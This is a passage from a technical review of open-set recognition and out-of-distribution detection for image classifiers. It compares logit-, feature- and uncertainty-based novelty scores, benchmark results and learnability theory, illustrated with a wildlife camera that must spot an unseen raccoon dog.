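Most papers used the highest softmax probability of an ordinary classifier as their baseline and reported large gains over it. Vaze and colleagues asked how much of the gain came from better training in general. They found that the baseline's often-cited AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet came from networks trained for only 30 passes over the data. With 100 passes, the AUROC was 68.9%.

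Vaze and colleagues first trained the softmax baseline, ARPL and ARPL + CS with the same small network on the standard benchmarks, using five choices of known classes for each. They then compared each model's accuracy on the known classes with its AUROC for detecting unseen ones. The correlation was 0.95, but this slightly overstates the support for their hypothesis because it pools easy datasets like MNIST with hard ones like TinyImageNet, and easy datasets tend to raise both measures. A test on TinyImageNet alone avoids this problem. In that test, they improved the training recipe step by step, with longer training, stronger image distortions and softened labels. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, AUROC rose from 68.9% to 83.0%, and the correlation was 0.93.

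On ImageNet they tested existing networks of many designs on the same close ("hard") and distant ("easy") sets of unseen classes they had used to examine openness. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among ResNets, a single family of designs, it was 0.99 or higher on both. One transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the "unseen" classes.

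Vaze and colleagues also replaced the highest softmax probability with the highest logit. The overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels out, is useful. The table shows AUROC in per cent on the standard benchmarks. "Better training" means the improved recipe.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL + CS, as published | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
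| ARPL + CS, better training | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest softmax, better training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest logit, better training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

With the same improved training, ARPL + CS and the ordinary classifier with the highest logit differ by 0.03 points on average.

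### Why accuracy and detection might go together

Vaze and colleagues first offer an explanation based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the inputs it labels with 80% confidence. Minimizing cross-entropy, the usual training loss, would yield perfect calibration if the training data were infinite. If a network with lower test error is closer to that ideal, its low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong, such as the input belonging to an unseen class.

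This argument has a gap, because calibration describes how a classifier behaves on inputs like those in its training data. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on foxes, badgers and deer and still assign a 99% probability to a raccoon dog being a fox, because its calibration was measured without any raccoon dogs. The argument also concerns probabilities, and the highest logit is not a probability.

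Their second explanation fits the logit score better. Doubling a picture's features also doubles its logits, if the head adds no constants. Take a picture with logits of 2 for fox, 0 for badger and −1 for a third class. If it shows a fox, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. If it shows a badger, doubling them raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. Training therefore enlarges the features of pictures the network gets right and shrinks those of pictures that are hard to classify. Vaze and colleagues plotted the average size of the features during training and found that it grew much more for known classes than for unseen ones. Feature size alone was a good detector of unseen classes.

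### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues criticised the standard benchmarks for using small datasets and not defining what makes a class new. For example, a model trained to recognise aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks may reject a picture of a bee because of its colours and textures, without having learned anything about kinds of objects.

Their Semantic Shift Benchmark combines the ImageNet test described above with three datasets, which cover 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft types. About half of the classes in each are known. Annotators had marked 312 visual attributes in every bird picture, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging these marks over a species gives a description of it, and comparing descriptions shows which unseen species look most like a known one. Of the 100 unseen bird species, 32 count as easy, 34 as medium and 34 as hard.

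On the birds, an ordinary classifier that used its highest logit as the score reached an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy species and 79.3% on the rest, while the specialized method, ARPL, reached 83.5% and 75.5%. On ImageNet, ARPL was ahead by about a point. Vaze and colleagues took this as further evidence that ARPL offered no consistent advantage. They asked in their title whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need, and concluded only that they could not reject the idea.

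### Whether the finding has held

Later tests support the ordinary classifier more strongly than they support scoring with its highest logit. Bisgin and colleagues built three test protocols from ImageNet and combined three training methods with five scores. In the easiest protocol, the known classes are dogs and the unseen ones include vehicles and food. In the hardest, known and unseen classes are similar. The highest logit had the best AUROC on all three, but the researchers object that AUROC doesn't measure whether known classes are identified correctly. So they also measured how many known images a system both accepts and classifies correctly when the threshold lets through a fixed share of unseen images. The figures below are for a network with ordinary training.

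| Score | Easiest protocol: AUROC | Easiest: correct when 1% of unseen pass | Hardest protocol: AUROC | Hardest: correct when 10% of unseen pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 88.1% | 31.9% | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| Highest logit | 96.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 92.0% | 55.4% | 81.0% | 54.6% |

On the easiest protocol, OpenMax beats the highest logit at the strict threshold despite a lower AUROC. On the hardest protocol, the highest logit is slightly worse than plain softmax at the 10% threshold, and Bisgin and colleagues found no method that clearly improved on softmax there. The highest logit's one practical advantage is that a threshold on it could keep the share of accepted unseen pictures down to 1% on the hardest protocol, although the system then got only 21% of known pictures right. No softmax or OpenMax threshold could do this, a problem that arises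 when too many unseen pictures score almost exactly 1.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran another large comparison in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. Outlier Exposure, which trains on real images of things outside the known classes, did best on standard benchmarks but struggled at large scale. Scores sensitive to the magnitude of the features consistently showed promise.

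van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, tested five ways of training with five scores, on small CIFAR benchmarks and on the three ImageNet protocols. On the CIFAR benchmarks ARPL brought consistent but negligible gains over ordinary training, whichever score they used. For networks trained on known classes only, the benefit of a score was also almost independent of the training method. This agrees with Vaze and colleagues. The best scores at large scale were PostMax and GHOST, newer methods that, unlike the highest logit, use both the logits and the features beneath them.

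Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the trouble with Outlier Exposure to a failure they call magnitude collapse. Outlier Exposure and a related method, Objectosphere, train on real examples from outside the known classes and push their features towards zero. If the examples resemble a known class, that class's features shrink too. In a test with handwritten characters, they trained both methods on outside examples that looked like the digits 1 and 9. At the working threshold, the methods recognised only 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the score used, but over 96% of the digits that had no lookalikes.

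A plain extra output for "other" avoided the collapse and, combined with PostMax, gained 8.3 points on the hardest protocol in the area under a curve that combines rejection and correct naming. An ordinary classifier can therefore be improved on if suitable negatives are available. This result is less settled than the one about ARPL, because Bisgin and colleagues had found an extra output worse than a method related to Outlier Exposure in nearly all their tests. Their version gave negative images less weight in training, which may account for some of the difference.

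Specialised training looks better on birds, cars and aircraft. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with methods that arrange features on a sphere, with compact classes spread well apart. For the easy unseen birds, ordinary training with the softmax score gave an AUROC of 73.2%, and SpHOR, the best existing spherical method, gave 80.8%. The paper's own addition, which adjusts label smoothing for each image, raised that to 81.8%.

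Accuracy on known classes may still matter despite these gains. The four spherical methods rank in the same order by accuracy on known birds (71.7%, 74.2%, 75.9% and 77.1%) as by AUROC on the easy unseen birds (76.7%, 78.0%, 79.4% and 80.8%), though the two rankings differ for aircraft. On the same birds, the ordinary classifier of Vaze and colleagues had an accuracy of 86.2% and an AUROC of 88.3%, both higher than any in the newer study. The two studies pretrained their networks differently and trained them for different lengths of time, so the numbers are not directly comparable. It remains unclear whether a spherical method would still beat an ordinary classifier trained that well.

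A good classifier is not always available, either. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes a model that sorts brain recordings into three types of seizure. Its accuracy on patients it had not trained on ranged from 55% to 74%, depending on which type the researchers left out. The AUROC for unknown seizure types was 55% with the softmax score, barely above chance, and 64% with a score computed from the logits. The researchers attribute the limit to the classifier, since a score added afterwards can use only the distinctions the network has learned. Class-incremental training can also produce a weak classifier, as it does on Split CIFAR-100.

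## Out-of-distribution detection: scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers first proposed the highest softmax probability and the highest logit as scores for this task. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) notes that people often use "OOD detection" and "open-set recognition" interchangeably. The two differ because a distribution can change without any new class appearing.

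Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of out-of-distribution data in earlier work, so they wrote one for distributions over pairs of an input and its label. A second distribution is out-of-distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. They also redefined open space risk using probabilities instead of volumes. If a detector accepts 95% of known images and 30% of raccoon dog images, its risk is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95), or 24%. This version no longer needs an arbitrary ball S, but it needs images of unseen classes, so it can only be computed on a benchmark.

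### A new class or new conditions

A semantic shift introduces inputs of a new class. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not their labels, as when photographs become blurry or cartoons replace them. If the camera's software trained only on daylight pictures, a fox filmed at night in infrared is a covariate shift, and a raccoon dog filmed in daylight is a semantic shift. The infrared fox may look less like the training pictures than the raccoon dog because it has no colour.

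Infrared images of foxes and images of raccoon dogs are both out-of-distribution under the formal definition, because a daylight training set contains neither. However, Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution in their benchmark, since blurring a photo of a dog, for example, doesn't change its class.

A continual learner should treat only the raccoon dog as a new concept. If it also created a class for infrared foxes, it would have to distinguish two classes of fox, and it might well put infrared badgers in the infrared fox class. Flagging an infrared fox can still be useful because the software may misclassify it, but the remedy is to add infrared fox pictures to the existing fox class.

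Existing scores separate the two kinds of shift poorly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text and counted tweets as out-of-distribution, although the same parts of speech occur in both. The highest softmax probability separated the two sources with an AUROC of 80%. Zhang and colleagues instead wanted detectors to ignore such changes, so they counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet's known classes as in-distribution. For unseen classes that resemble the known ones, this lowered the AUROC of the highest softmax probability from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than ten points. A camera with such a detector would wrongly flag many foxes photographed at night as possible new species.

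### Near and far

OOD data are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they do not. For the camera, a raccoon dog is near and a tractor is far. The boundary varies between papers. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, and far datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, version 1.5 uses other small photographs of objects as near data, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far data.

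ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any image resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets for ImageNet into near and far by how well detectors performed on them, which makes some performance gap between the two groups inevitable. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists two of these far datasets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, as near, so "near-OOD" results from different papers may not be comparable.

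### Scores from the logits

Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a novelty score from a trained network without retraining it. The simplest use only the logits z_1, …, z_K. Each score below is higher for more familiar inputs.

- Highest softmax probability: the largest exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]
- Highest logit: the largest z_c
- Negative energy: −E(x) = T · log[exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)], where T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1

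Suppose one picture has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another has logits of 4, −4 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same in both.

| Score | Logits 10, 2, 1 | Logits 4, −4, −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Highest softmax probability, temperature 10 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Highest logit | 10 | 4 |
| Negative energy | 10.0005 | 4.0005 |

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed scoring inputs by their highest logit because softmax confidence is misleading when many classes look alike. If a classifier had separate classes for red, arctic and corsac foxes, an ordinary fox might get logits of 10, 9.9 and 9.8. Its highest softmax probability would be only 37%, yet its highest logit would still be 10. Using the highest logit instead of softmax confidence raised the average AUROC from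 76.0% to 85.8% when the known classes were 365 types of scene, but by only 0.14 points when they were the ten distinct classes of CIFAR-10.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They show that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. For the first picture this is −10.0005 + 10 = −0.0005. Known inputs tend to have a low energy and a high logit, so adding the two cancels much of the signal that separates them from unfamiliar inputs. The negative energy is almost the same as the highest logit when one class dominates, but it also rises when several classes have high logits, so three logits of 3 give a negative energy of 4.1.

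Liu and colleagues argue that the energy reflects how densely the training data lie around an input. The training loss only weakly supports this, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. The two pictures in the table have the same loss for any given label, so the loss doesn't require familiar pictures to have high logits, though in practice they often do. In one example from the paper, a house number and a photograph of a known class had softmax probabilities of 0.99 and 1.0, but negative energies of 7.1 and 11.2.

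ODIN, the method Liang and colleagues introduced, changes the softmax score in two ways. It divides all the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, before applying softmax. At such temperatures the score ranks pictures by the gap between the highest logit and the average logit. As the table shows, a temperature cannot separate two pictures whose gaps are the same. ODIN also changes the input x slightly before scoring it:

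x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

Here S is the softmax score at the chosen temperature, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is a small step. Each pixel moves in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues found that this raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network for every image.

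### Scores from the features

Other scores measure distances between the features h(x) of a new picture and those of the training pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the Mahalanobis score as

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here μ_c is the mean of the features of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the known classes vary a lot. Suppose the fox mean is (5, 5), the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Pictures at (7, 5) and (5, 7) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the second picture is scored as much more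 unfamiliar.

The relative Mahalanobis score takes an input's distance to each class and subtracts its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. This removes deviations unrelated to any particular class, and *SABRE* (2026) credits it with better detection of out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the training data.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a picture's features to those of its k-th nearest training picture, with a minus sign if high scores should mean "familiar". If the three closest training pictures are at distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the distance for k = 3 is 0.9. The score does not depend on each class forming one rounded cloud, but it needs stored features from the training pictures, which is a problem for a continual learner that has lost its old data. Zhang and colleagues warn that stored features also expose a system to privacy attacks.

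These scores fail when the network gives known and unseen classes the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Scores from the logits have the same problem, because the network computes the logits from the features. They also don't separate uncertainty between known classes from uncertainty about an unfamiliar input. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects of several known classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with pictures of unseen classes, the AUROC was around 60%.

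### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure trains the network on pictures from outside the known classes as well. The loss is

average of CE(f(x), y) over known pictures + α · average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

CE is the cross-entropy loss, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With three classes, an outlier to which the model assigns probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% has a loss of 1.84. An even split has the lowest possible loss, 1.10.

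Liu and colleagues instead penalise known pictures whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. Their outliers came from a collection of 80 million web images, minus those that appear in the CIFAR datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the average FPR95 on six unfamiliar datasets was 33.0% with no outliers in training, 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with Liu and colleagues' penalties.

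A detector trained on outliers may have information about the unknown classes, depending on which outliers it saw. Geng and colleagues call these outliers known unknown classes, and a fair test must use different classes as the unseen ones. In the first version of OpenOOD the two sets overlapped, which Zhang and colleagues say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. They kept the classes separate in version 1.5, but similarity between outliers and test images still affects the results. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on near data, compared with 81.1% for the best post-hoc score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the outliers resembling one of the near datasets. On far data, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, slightly below the nearest-neighbour score.

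Networks with an extra output for "anything else" have a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Bisgin and colleagues also report that most methods do well on the negative classes used in training but poorly on unseen ones.

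Outliers therefore carry information about the unseen classes that resemble them. Photos of hikers and cars, along with empty frames, would help the camera reject a tractor, but not a raccoon dog. Photos of a hundred Asian mammals probably would help it reject the raccoon dog, but somebody would have to guess that an Asian mammal might appear.

Outlier exposure can also lower accuracy on covariate-shifted images. In a test by Li and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the drop was more than ten points. The camera might therefore make more mistakes on foxes photographed in infrared.

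### How the detectors rank

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about forty methods under the same conditions. The table shows AUROC in per cent for the scores above and for ASH, which trims and rescales the features before computing the energy. The CIFAR-10 figures are for a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
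| Highest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Highest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

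No method is best on every dataset. For example, ASH is the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. On data similar to ImageNet, the best scoring method in 2023 was only about two points ahead of the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed as a score about seven years earlier.

Changing the training images helped more than changing the score. ASH reached 82.2% when the model was trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image.

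The ranking also depends on the network. ASH lost much of its advantage on transformers, and the relative Mahalanobis score did better on them than on ResNets. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks in 2026, and versions of the Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95 on six of them. The leading versions first scale every feature vector to the same length. With EVA02-L, a large transformer, the best detector for each of the two near datasets in OpenOOD v1.5 reached AUROCs of 92.7% and 96.7%. These results are much better than those from 2023, but EVA02-L had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which is the source of the "unseen" classes in one of those datasets.

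Their own test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is much harder. Expert annotators confirmed that its 655 images, all from ImageNet's validation set, show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One image, originally labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small fish. With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 on these images was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on the easier of the two near datasets.

Side-information could close most of this gap. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model that compares an image with written class names. With only the known class names, its FPR95 was 71.8%. Adding lookalikes that a language model listed for each known class lowered it to 51.3%, and adding the true names of the unseen classes lowered it to 6.0%. The model could tell the images apart when given the right names, but the names of unseen classes are not available in open-set recognition.

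Good results on photographs may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested post-hoc detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no labelled examples of failures had a median AUROC within one point of chance.

### When detection can be learned at all

If a detector accepts any inputs, unseen classes could fall entirely within the region it accepts. It would then reject none of them, and would be right at most half the time if known and unseen inputs were equally common. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem to this effect. Any guarantee that a detector will recognize unseen classes therefore needs an assumption about those classes.

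Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, studied which assumptions make detection learnable. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, as it gets more known examples, approaches the best achievable result for every combination of known and unseen data under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable in general if known and unseen data can overlap, and it can be unlearnable even if they never overlap.

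Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the second result and disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They showed that a lack of overlap is not enough even for an algorithm that can collect any number of examples before stopping. Suppose the foxes lie at scattered points between 4 and 6 on a single feature. After a thousand foxes, gaps remain between the points, and the next animal in a gap could be a fox or a raccoon dog. A detector therefore risks accepting raccoon dogs if it accepts the gaps and rejecting new foxes if it doesn't.

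This problem can be solved if known and unseen data are always at least a distance τ apart. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a known example without accepting any raccoon dogs, and it accepts more of the foxes as examples accumulate. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. If the known data also lie within a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri found that the minimum distance isn't needed if the probability densities are smooth enough.

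These results fit the gap between near and far data. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose classes and styles both differ clearly from the known ones, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. For near data, the minimum distance would have to exist in the features, and it did not exist in the experiment with cats and dogs.

### Choosing the threshold

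Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted the AUROC partly because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but this can hide large differences between detectors. When Liu and colleagues compared detectors without training on outliers, the energy score beat the highest softmax probability by only one point in average AUROC (91.9% against 90.9%), but its FPR95 was 18 points lower. On pictures of textures, the energy score had a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%) but a better FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%).

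The usual method sets the threshold using only known data, so that the detector accepts, say, 95% of it. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance but doesn't control how many animals of unseen species the detector accepts as known. Choosing a threshold that catches a given share of raccoon dogs, for example, would require pictures of raccoon dogs. The false-alarm rate also holds only while the known inputs stay the same. If the threshold was set on daylight pictures, the detector flags 50 of 1,000 daylight pictures of known animals. If half of the 1,000 are infrared and the detector flags 20% of those, it flags 125 in total.

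The best threshold also depends on what happens to the flagged pictures. If a person checks each one, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, so a threshold that flags many pictures makes sense. If the software trains a new class on them automatically, every fox among them becomes a mislabeled training example, so it should flag only the most unfamiliar pictures, even though it will miss more raccoon dogs. A continual learner has to choose the threshold repeatedly because each update can change the scores, and it may no longer have the old pictures it needs to set it.

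## Uncertainty as a sign that a concept is new

One way for a continual learner to find new concepts is to look among the inputs that leave its model uncertain. A model is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several classes, or when slightly different versions of it give different answers. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model is uncertain about inputs from classes it has not learned.
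2. It is confident about inputs from classes it has learned.
3. A threshold on uncertainty therefore separates the novel inputs from the rest.

The third step follows only if the first two hold. The camera's classifier would have to be uncertain about raccoon dogs and confident about foxes, badgers and deer.

### Ambiguous inputs and missing data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. A blurred shape at dusk could be a fox or a badger, and more training pictures would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data can reduce it. A model that was never trained on raccoon dogs should have high epistemic uncertainty about them, and only epistemic uncertainty suggests a new class.

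Researchers usually separate the two with entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities p_1, …, p_K are spread over K classes:

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have equal probability. With natural logarithms, (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693 and (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.056.

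An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. Averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble's prediction, and the entropy of that prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Li and colleagues set out the standard reading, in which the first part is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, and it is zero when all members output the same probabilities.

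*JUCAL* (2026) contrasts two extreme cases, one where every member is undecided and one where every member is certain but they favour different classes. For fox and badger, the figures might be:

| Picture | Members' outputs | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape at dusk | all (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Raccoon dog | half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

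The average is an even split for both pictures, so they have the same total entropy. A single network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both doesn't distinguish them either.

### Estimating disagreement as classes are added

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times, with different random starting weights and a different order of the data. With K members, it needs K training runs, K stored networks and K evaluations per input. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares an input with the training data, so it detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members happen to respond to them differently. When the camera's classifier gains a raccoon dog class, every member must be updated and can lose accuracy on badgers as a result.

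Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Leaving it on after training and running the same picture many times gives predictions from a sample of slightly different networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) recommends it when ensembles need too much computation. Any continual-learning method that can update one network can also update this uncertainty estimate. *PRISM-AMC* (2026) tested it in a continual learner that recognises types of radio signal, holding out each of eleven types in turn. The average AUROC for detecting the missing type was 69.6%, and it varied strongly from type to type.

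Bayesian neural networks give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. They commonly store a mean and a variance per weight, which doubles the number of stored values, and each prediction still requires sampling the weights several times. In theory this method is ideal for continual learning, because the distribution after task 1 becomes the starting point for task 2, and Bayes' rule gives the same result as training on both tasks at once. But nobody can compute the exact distribution for a large network, so every update adds an approximation error. Elastic weight consolidation, which barely helped in the class-incremental tests, is a rough version of this method.

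Evidential networks need only one pass through one network. They output an amount of evidence e_c, zero or more, for each of C classes. Adding 1 to each gives α_c, and the sum of all α_c is S. The probability of class c is α_c / S. The vacuity, C / S, measures the lack of evidence, and the dissonance measures how far the evidence conflicts. With three classes:

| Picture | Evidence (fox, badger, deer) | Highest probability | Vacuity | Dissonance |
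|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fox | 27, 0, 0 | 93.3% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shape at dusk | 27, 27, 0 | 49.1% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ideal response to a raccoon dog | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0 |

Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023) built a class-incremental learner of this kind in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Its training loss rewards evidence for the right class, penalises evidence for wrong ones, and keeps the predictions for old classes close to those of the previous model. The learner also replays 20 stored pictures per class.

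On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, vacuity separated learned from unseen classes with an average AUROC of 72.4%, compared with 67.2% for the best of five post-hoc scores on an ordinary continual learner. The FPR95 fell from about 90% to 76%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. With ten smaller tasks, the AUROC gain was only two points.

The gain probably comes more from the training than from the new score. Aguilar and colleagues compute the evidence as exp(z_c), so S is the number of classes plus the softmax denominator. Vacuity therefore ranks pictures exactly as the same network's energy score would.

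An FPR95 of 76% is still poor. Much of the error came from the old classes, whose vacuity rose as training continued. After the second task, the FPR95 was 86% when only the old classes counted as known.

The amounts of evidence are hard to interpret. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) found that these methods generally do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, because the penalty in the training loss largely sets its level. The networks still do well at detection, perhaps because it only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) found that a standard evidential network's epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose with more training data, when by definition it should fall.

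### "Uncertain is not unknown"

Boult and colleagues reject both premises. In their words, "uncertain is not unknown", and unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system.

An ambiguous picture, such as a shape seen at dusk, can belong to a known class and still have high entropy, so a threshold on entropy would flag it as novel. Using disagreement between predictions instead should avoid this error, since disagreement should be low for ambiguous pictures. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives this as an advantage of mutual information. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that entropy also works on curated datasets with few ambiguous pictures. This might explain entropy's good results on benchmarks, but those results may not carry over to uncurated pictures, such as those a camera takes at night.

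The reply works only if the measured disagreement ignores ambiguity, and recent evidence suggests it does not. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% house numbers. Disagreement rose with the average entropy of the networks' predictions, so ambiguous known pictures scored high on both. The house numbers did not have systematically higher disagreement than the known pictures. The researchers then ranked the pictures by each uncertainty score, discarded the most uncertain first, and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement gave the worst ranking of the scores they tried, behind both the highest softmax probability and the average entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity.

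Aldomà and colleagues also show that disagreement among M members cannot exceed log M, which is 1.61 for five members. They attribute part of the failure to this cap, but it probably matters less than they suggest, because ensembles often disagree very little. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained members made very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. In the image segmentation study, too, the epistemic part of the uncertainty was much smaller than the aleatoric part for nearly all models, though this was less pronounced for ensembles than for other methods.

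The second half of the objection is more serious because separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not address it. Suppose all five members distinguish foxes from badgers and deer by body size and fur colour. A raccoon dog is the size of a fox, and all five may classify it as a fox with 97% probability, so entropy and disagreement would both be low. An ensemble's uncertainty only covers how to divide inputs among the known classes, because no member has an output for anything else. A Bayesian network has the same limit.

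Bendale and Boult also noted that nobody had shown that a threshold on uncertainty limits open space risk in deep networks.

Networks make confident mistakes of this kind in experiments. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that scores from the logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all the scores did about as well as chance.

Disagreement can also be low for a class that the model has barely learned. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), on aircraft detection, describes a class with so few examples that every sampled network scores a competing class higher by about the same margin. Disagreement is therefore near zero where data are scarcest. The same could happen to badgers in a continual learner that has almost forgotten them.

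Li and colleagues argue that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not fix these problems, because even a perfect estimate would miss the raccoon dog. With unlimited pictures of known classes, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though it has never seen a raccoon dog. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer that classified images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a fixed network. As the training data grew, its detection of new classes got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

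This argument is strongest for models with few adjustable parameters, like that final layer. A more flexible model could have no uncertainty about how to label foxes and badgers and still be uncertain where it has no data. Whether real networks behave like this is an empirical question, and the segmentation study reports that the loss of disagreement is worse in larger networks.

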